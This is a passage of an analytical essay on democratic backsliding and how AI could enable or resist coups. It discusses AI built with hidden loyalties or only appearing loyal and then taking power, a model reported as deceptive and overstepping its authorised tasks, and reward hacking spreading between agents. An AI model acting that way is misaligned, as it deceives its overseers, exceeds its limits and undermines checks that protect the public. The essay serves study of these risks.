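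The United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, mostly in the second year. The table shows how long other leaders took to cause a decline that large.

| Country and leader | Time for a similar decline |
|---|---|
| United States, Donald Trump | About one year |
| Hungary, Viktor Orbán | Over four years |
| Serbia, Aleksandar Vučić | Eight years |
| India, Narendra Modi | About ten years |
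| Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | About ten years |

Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger drop in a single year. Five of those drops followed military coups, and the sixth followed the Tunisian president's seizure of power from parliament.

The index can fall quickly without a leader consolidating power quickly. The American score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, but the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The four law firms that sued over Trump's executive orders that year all won in the district court. By the measure used for the six countries above, the United States had lost none of its four checks by the end of 2025. The comparison could understate the change, because V-Dem rates elections only in years when they take place, so its 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 election.

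Some political scientists distrust such ratings more generally. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little worldwide decline in more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and argued that experts may have become more pessimistic. This is a serious reason to doubt small changes in global averages, but it is less convincing for Hungary or El Salvador, where the replacement of judges and the rewriting of constitutions are matters of public record.

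Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of these have since become autocracies. Eight of the other 13 entered the list only in the last two editions, so the share that become autocracies may rise.

### Failed attempts and disputed dates

All six rulers succeeded, at least for some years, which makes their methods look more reliable than they were. On 7 December 2022 another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, announced that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. The army and the police refused to support him. Congress removed him within hours, and the police arrested him the same day.

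Castillo used much the same method as Fujimori and also faced a hostile Congress, but he was unpopular and had not secured the generals' support beforehand. The comparison suggests that the army's consent was decisive in Peru. The Kapp Putsch and South Korea's martial law of 2024 also failed when too few people carried out orders. If a list of fast seizures left out these failed attempts, readers would mainly conclude that speed works.

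The starting dates are open to dispute too. Gottwald's takeover looks very fast if measured from the ministers' resignations in February 1948, but slow if measured from his appointment as prime minister 20 months earlier. Germany took more than three years to lose its four checks if the count starts in July 1930, when Chancellor Brüning used the president's powers to override the Reichstag.

End dates cause similar trouble. Historians variously date Mussolini's dictatorship from his speech of January 1925, the laws of November 1926 or the electoral law of 1928. V-Dem has classified Hungary as an autocracy since 2018, five years after Fidesz gained its majority on the Constitutional Court, yet the opposition won the 2026 election. With so few cases, moving one date by a year or two can change which explanation seems to fit.

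### Whether fast seizures last longer

Speed has not predicted how long these governments lasted. The table counts from the day the first check fell.

| Country | First to last loss | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7 months | 12 years | Military defeat |
| Italy | 32 months | 19 years | The king dismissed Mussolini during the war |
| Czechoslovakia | 7 months | 41 years | Mass protests after Soviet support weakened |
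| Peru | Same day | 8 years | Scandal, then removal by Congress |
| Hungary | 35 months | 16 years | Election defeat |
| El Salvador | Same day | 5 years so far | Still in power |

The fast group includes both the longest-lasting government and the shortest-lived of those that have ended. Nord and colleagues do not test whether durability varies with speed, but their cases are just as mixed. Russia, Turkey, Poland and Brazil all declined gradually. Russia and Turkey became stable autocracies, while Poland and Brazil reversed course after elections, before democracy had broken down. The juntas that seized power in Myanmar in 2021 and Burkina Faso in 2022 still ruled at the end of 2025, but it is too soon to tell how durable they are.

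How these governments ended depended largely on which checks they had left in place. In July 1943, with Allied troops in Sicily, King Victor Emmanuel dismissed Mussolini, which he had declined to do in 1924, and had him arrested. In Peru, Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels. McMillan and Zoido (2004) found in his own records that a typical bribe to a channel owner was about a hundred times larger than one to a politician, which suggests that he feared television most. In September 2000 a small cable channel he did not control broadcast a video of him paying a congressman, and Fujimori was out of office within ten weeks. In Hungary, Orbán had left his opponents the right to compete in elections.

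Hitler and Gottwald left no such opening. After Hindenburg's death no institution in Germany could lawfully remove Hitler. In Czechoslovakia, reform began inside the ruling party in 1968, and Soviet troops ended it. A complete takeover therefore seems harder to reverse from within than a partial one, whether it took months or years.

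## Which of these conditions AI could reproduce, strengthen or weaken

A ruler can remove an obstacle at once only if other people carry out the order. Fujimori needed soldiers to surround Congress, and Göring needed clerks and prison guards as well as stormtroopers. Replacing an institution's human staff with AI systems (AI substitution) could free a ruler from depending on such people. AI could also change how governments identify opponents, how quickly they act on orders and whether institutions yield at the same time.

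### The argument about loyal AI staff

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, argues that AI could let one person seize power without human supporters. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, whose loyalty they have to earn and keep, and that reliance spreads power through society. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, public administration and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Developers could train such systems to obey one person. After taking power, that ruler could replace strikers with machines, and eventually his own allies too.

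The report describes two further dangers: someone could build AI systems with a hidden loyalty, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Either could help a company's executives as well as a head of state.

Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow laws and ethical norms. But a head of state usually commands the armed forces, so he can present a demand for its obedience as normal. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when laws, orders and moral rules conflict. In a war, governments may deploy systems without proper checks. In one of their report's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first.

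*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans a coup. It argues that a government depends on its people for security forces, so it can't do too much harm to the population it recruits from, and the forces can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both constraints. States have ordinary reasons to automate, such as saving money and keeping up with rivals. They may also prefer AI officials because these would not build up power bases of their own or challenge authority out of conviction. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

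Nobody can yet measure how likely an AI-enabled coup is. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance for the United States at about 10 per cent but called the figure "very made up". He reasoned that there might be two uncertain steps, each about 40 per cent likely, which would give 16 per cent. He also wondered whether the figure should be higher, because either a company or a president might make the attempt.

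### What loyal AI would have changed in past cases

In Germany in 1933, most of the staff whom AI might have replaced stayed in their posts and obeyed. AI would have made the most difference where and when people refused to obey.

| Case | People who held back or bargained | What obedient AI staff might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1920 | Ministry officials, the central bank, strikers | Kapp could have run the ministries and paid his soldiers |
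| Prussia, July 1932 | Hardly anyone | Little |
| German civil service, 1933 | A few officials | Little at first |
| German army, June 1934 | Commanders who wanted the SA eliminated | Hitler could have ignored their demand |
| Seoul, December 2024 | Officers who stalled or kept troops back | Forces could have reached the Assembly before most lawmakers |

The Seoul case supports Forethought's argument best. Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the purpose of the flight. An automated system that cleared any flight ordered by the president would not have caused that delay. In Berlin, AI could have replaced the officials and bank clerks who refused to work for Kapp, but replacing the 12 million strikers would have required an enormous number of robots.

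People who obeyed Hitler often got something in return. He promised the generals that the army would stay separate from the SA, accepted Hindenburg's exemptions for Jewish war veterans, and told his governors to keep competent businessmen. With AI staff, he could have refused more such concessions. He would also have had less need of the SA, whose three million men were making their own demands by 1934. Loyal AI might have made little difference to how fast Hitler took power, but it would have left him freer to do what he wanted afterwards.

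*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes the civil service as ballast that slows institutional change. (DOGE was Elon Musk's cost-cutting team under President Trump.) A new president has to persuade or replace thousands of officials, but he could redirect AI systems by changing their instructions. The German purge suggests that this would save less time than it seems. Some cases stayed open until 1937, but fear of dismissal had made most officials adapt long before then.

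Much would also depend on who controls the instructions given to AI systems. In January 1933 the conservatives focused on the number of cabinet seats and let Göring have the Prussian police. In an automated government, the office that sets the instructions for police and personnel systems could matter as much as control of the Prussian police did, and politicians negotiating a coalition might easily dismiss it as a technical post.

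### How far governments and armed forces have automated

In April 2025 the White House budget office told every American federal agency to speed up its use of AI. A year later, the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. About half were in operation or in trials. Agencies labelled 445 of the uses "high-impact" because they can influence decisions that affect people legally or materially. Of these, 384 were in three departments: Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security.

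A count of uses does not show how much authority each system has, because a program that sorts letters counts the same in an inventory as one that helps decide whom to investigate. It also does not show how many officials the systems have replaced, or whether a person still makes the final decision.

The December 2025 essay *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, from Schneier on Security, gives examples from all three branches of government. A new programme in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, rewards companies for using AI to reject requests for treatment that the government considers wasteful. A Colombian judge used AI to help decide a case in 2023, and an American appeals judge has used it for a second opinion on what words in a statute mean. The essay concludes that people are already governed with AI but will not be fully governed by it anytime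 soon.

Armed forces use AI widely but have not replaced their soldiers with it. Forethought's report described the military AI of 2025 as designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for obeying the law. The American defence department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. An internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In November 2026 governments at a UN conference agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

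A president who wanted to arrest the leaders of parliament in December 2026 would still need policemen or soldiers to do it. AI could already take over much more of the desk work behind the operation, including legal drafting and the kind of payments that officials refused to make for Kapp.

### AI systems that follow the law

One proposed safeguard is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) contrast this kind of system with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it might get the user into trouble. A law-following AI is also loyal, but it refuses to break the law for the user. Human officials can go to prison for carrying out illegal orders, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some of them. An AI system does not fear punishment, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build the restraint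 into it.

Their proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but not necessarily any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which evaluates the idea, notes that it rests on ordinary agency law, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law themselves. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress could enforce it in the United States by funding government AI agents only after agencies show, by a specified test, that the agents follow a core set of laws, including the constitution and the criminal law.

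Such systems would probably have refused to serve Kapp, who had no legal appointment, and might also have refused the order to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly in Seoul. But in Germany after 28 February 1933 they could have made things worse. Some local police near Hildesheim wrongly assumed that judges still had to review protective custody, but an AI system that had read the Fire Decree accurately would not have made that mistake.

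The preamble of the Reichstag Fire Decree referred only to Communist violence, so an AI system that read it strictly could have refused to detain Social Democrats, which might have protected some of them. But the Prussian interior ministry had extended the decree to Social Democrats, and the Supreme Court later accepted the Enabling Act. A system that deferred to ministries or courts would have accepted both the extension and the Act.

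Law-following AI therefore protects less well against a ruler who changes the law first than against one who breaks it openly. Davidson said in the AXRP interview that under current American law it might be legal to program military robots simply to obey the president, because the framers of the Constitution did not foresee a robot army. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether a law-following requirement would interfere with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

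There are also technical objections. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) doubts that anyone yet knows how to make AI agents treat the law as a duty rather than as a set of penalties to avoid. Even if researchers could measure the difference, agents might satisfy the measurement without achieving its purpose, as they have often done with others. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but not when AI does them at great speed and scale. For example, a police officer who reads one person's public posts poses little threat to democracy, but an AI system that reads everyone's could be a threat.

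AI systems that rigidly obey the law could also block legitimate change. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned the American colonies, which broke away from Britain illegally. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem and said that once a state has automated its government and army, its AI systems will be implicitly disposed to support one side or another in a constitutional crisis.

### AI systems that refuse illegitimate orders

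*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, notes that people who tried to seize power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of many others. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In the most extreme cases, Claude must never help. In others, it is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the action is open or concealed. The document adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them.

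The Enabling Act would have failed at least two of these tests. The government had detained deputies and put stormtroopers in the chamber, and the act removed parliament's control over legislation. Earlier steps would have been harder to judge. Hitler's appointment followed the constitution, and a two-week ban on a newspaper resembled measures the republic had used. By the time the pattern was obvious, a ruler could have replaced an AI system that refused to help with a compliant one.

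Refusal also has less effect when a ruler needs only inaction. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions restrict what Claude does, so Claude can always comply with them by doing nothing. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested that a small share of loyal military systems might be enough for a coup if all the others did nothing. The German army did nothing in March 1933 when Bavaria's minister-president asked it for help. But an AI required to intervene might misread a political crisis and use force against a lawful government.

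Commentators disagree about how Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models works as a safeguard. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* praises it for encouraging refusal rather than merely permitting it. An essay in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which this document does not set out to do. Both points are fair. A model trained this way could obstruct an illegitimate order, but citizens have no vote on the document and no court can stop the company from rewriting it.

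### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies can also refuse their customers directly. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the American defence department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

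The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This restricted the use of Claude by the armed forces and by military contractors in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had enough evidence to treat its continued use of Claude as a national security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

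The case shows that a supplier can refuse a government and that the government can punish it. Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public and brought it before judges, which a silent refusal inside a ministry might not have done. But it could not stop the department from buying AI elsewhere. The department had also signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025.

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one company, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems can't spread to all the systems they use. But a government with several suppliers can drop one that objects. The recommendation would work better if the law set minimum conditions for every supplier, because a government then couldn't avoid them by switching companies.

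The department also has a democratic argument on its side. An elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how its armed forces operate, and a company's objections could be mistaken or self-interested. This argument is strong as long as parliament and the courts can still restrain the government, but much weaker when a ruler is disabling them, which is when a supplier's refusal would matter most.

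### Unreliable obedience

Loyal AI staff would be useful to a ruler only if they reliably did what he wanted. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

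A cautious ruler might hesitate to give weapons to an AI system that exceeds its instructions, but such unreliability is a poor substitute for conscience. Colonel Kim refused because he suspected that the order was wrong, while an unreliable model could just as easily harm the people a law is meant to protect. The same defects would undermine AI that is supposed to follow the law.

An AI's unreliability deters only people who know about it. Forethought's report considers a ruler who uses AI that only appears loyal. His coup could succeed until the AI systems took power for themselves. The shelved model is reassuring in one respect, because the company's own tests found the problem before release. A ruler in a hurry might skip such tests or ignore the results, much as Göring enrolled 50,000 auxiliaries without checking whether they were suited to police work.

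### Screening officials for loyalty

In 1933 personnel offices relied on questionnaires and denunciations to learn officials' opinions, but AI can search for opinions in ordinary messages. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Musk's team was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in staff communications. Reuters cited two people with knowledge of the matter. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team.

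Such a search could cover everyone, which Göring's informants could not, but it would also accuse many people wrongly. Suppose that 2 per cent of 1.5 million officials are opponents, and that a system flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 27,000 opponents and 73,500 other people, so nearly three quarters of its accusations would be false. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever a government searches for a small group in a large population.

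False accusations might not trouble a ruler who wanted to frighten his staff. Turkey's government carried on after its prosecutors had admitted thousands of errors in the ByLock list. But the ruler would lose competent people to false accusations, and officials who knew about the screening would soon learn to write loyal messages, so after a few months the system might mostly measure how well they could pretend.

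Replacing officials with AI would also reduce the need for loyalty screening, since there would be fewer officials to check. Screening and replacement would probably matter at different stages. A ruler could screen the staff he still needed and automate the work of those he dismissed.

### Drafting and enforcing orders

Governments already use AI to write laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance written entirely by AI, the first law of its kind. According to the Schneier on Security essay, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI within about two years. Faster drafting would have made little difference in Germany, where Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree the day after the fire. Enforcement was slower, as the handling of civil service cases showed.

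AI could shorten the work of justifying mass dismissals. Turkey dismissed people by list, without giving individual reasons. With AI, a government could write a separate, plausible justification for each of 50,000 dismissals. A court would then have to examine the justifications one by one to show they were false, and by then the officials would have been out of work for months or years.

Schneier and Sanders warn that a single instruction could redirect an automated agency, for instance by changing whom the immigration authorities investigate first. In 1933, Göring's orders had to pass through many offices, each of which could misunderstand or delay them. The risk is greatest where a government has already centralised the work and officials have wide discretion.

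Opponents can use the same tools. Lawyers could prepare challenges faster, and legislators could analyse a long bill before voting on it. Faster challenges would help most in countries where courts can suspend an order quickly, as American judges did for the law firms in 2025. They would have helped very little against protective custody, which German judges could not review.

Automation might also leave better evidence of abuse. A changed instruction in a computer system can be easier to prove than a hint from a minister, if someone outside the government can inspect the records. Forethought recommends logging how people use powerful AI systems and reviewing the logs for misuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that a tax agency's AI could instead select political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a decision to do so. The law would have to require useful records before an abuse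 took place, because a ruler who has already disabled the courts has no reason to keep such records.

### Contagion between similar AI agents

Institutions that employ AI might give way together more easily than institutions staffed by people. The best evidence on how misconduct spreads between AI agents is Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), which covers 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected instead did little to deter them, and the agents also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

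In Granovetter's model, many of these agents had a threshold of one. But they were cheating on assigned tasks, not obeying a government's illegal orders, and developers train models more firmly against helping with a coup than against taking shortcuts. The results probably apply best to routine misconduct, such as approving detentions without checking the evidence. They are much weaker evidence about how AI systems in a court or an election commission would respond to an openly illegal order.

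Similar AI systems could also fail together without influencing each other, because copies of one model will often respond in the same way to the same order. Suppose that ten institutions each have a 10 per cent chance of giving way to an order. If they all use the same model and therefore always make the same decision, the chance that all ten give way is still 10 per cent, compared with one in ten billion if they decide independently.

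| Staff of the ten institutions | Chance that at least one gives way | Chance that all ten give way |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent staffs | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two independent models, five institutions each | 19% | 1 in 100 |
| One model | 10% | 1 in 10 |

If institutions all use the same AI model, it is less likely that at least one of them gives way, but far more likely that they all do. Having them all give way is worse for checks on power, because one court or newspaper that holds out can still expose or block what the others accept. Davidson suggested in the AXRP interview that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down.

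This protection depends on the models not copying each other. If one of the two models in the table gave way and the other followed 94 per cent of the time, as in Vaid's experiment, the chance of all ten institutions giving way would rise from 1 per cent to about 18 per cent, which is higher than with a single model. Vaid measured cheating, so the figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that buying from different companies is not enough if their systems can see each other give way.

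Keeping the systems apart would reduce this risk but also prevent them from learning that others had refused. In the spring of 1933, German doctors similarly could not tell how many of their colleagues objected to Hitler. It might be better for each AI system to decide separately and for a human body, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, to publish the refusals afterwards. That would work only while the body was still independent of the government.
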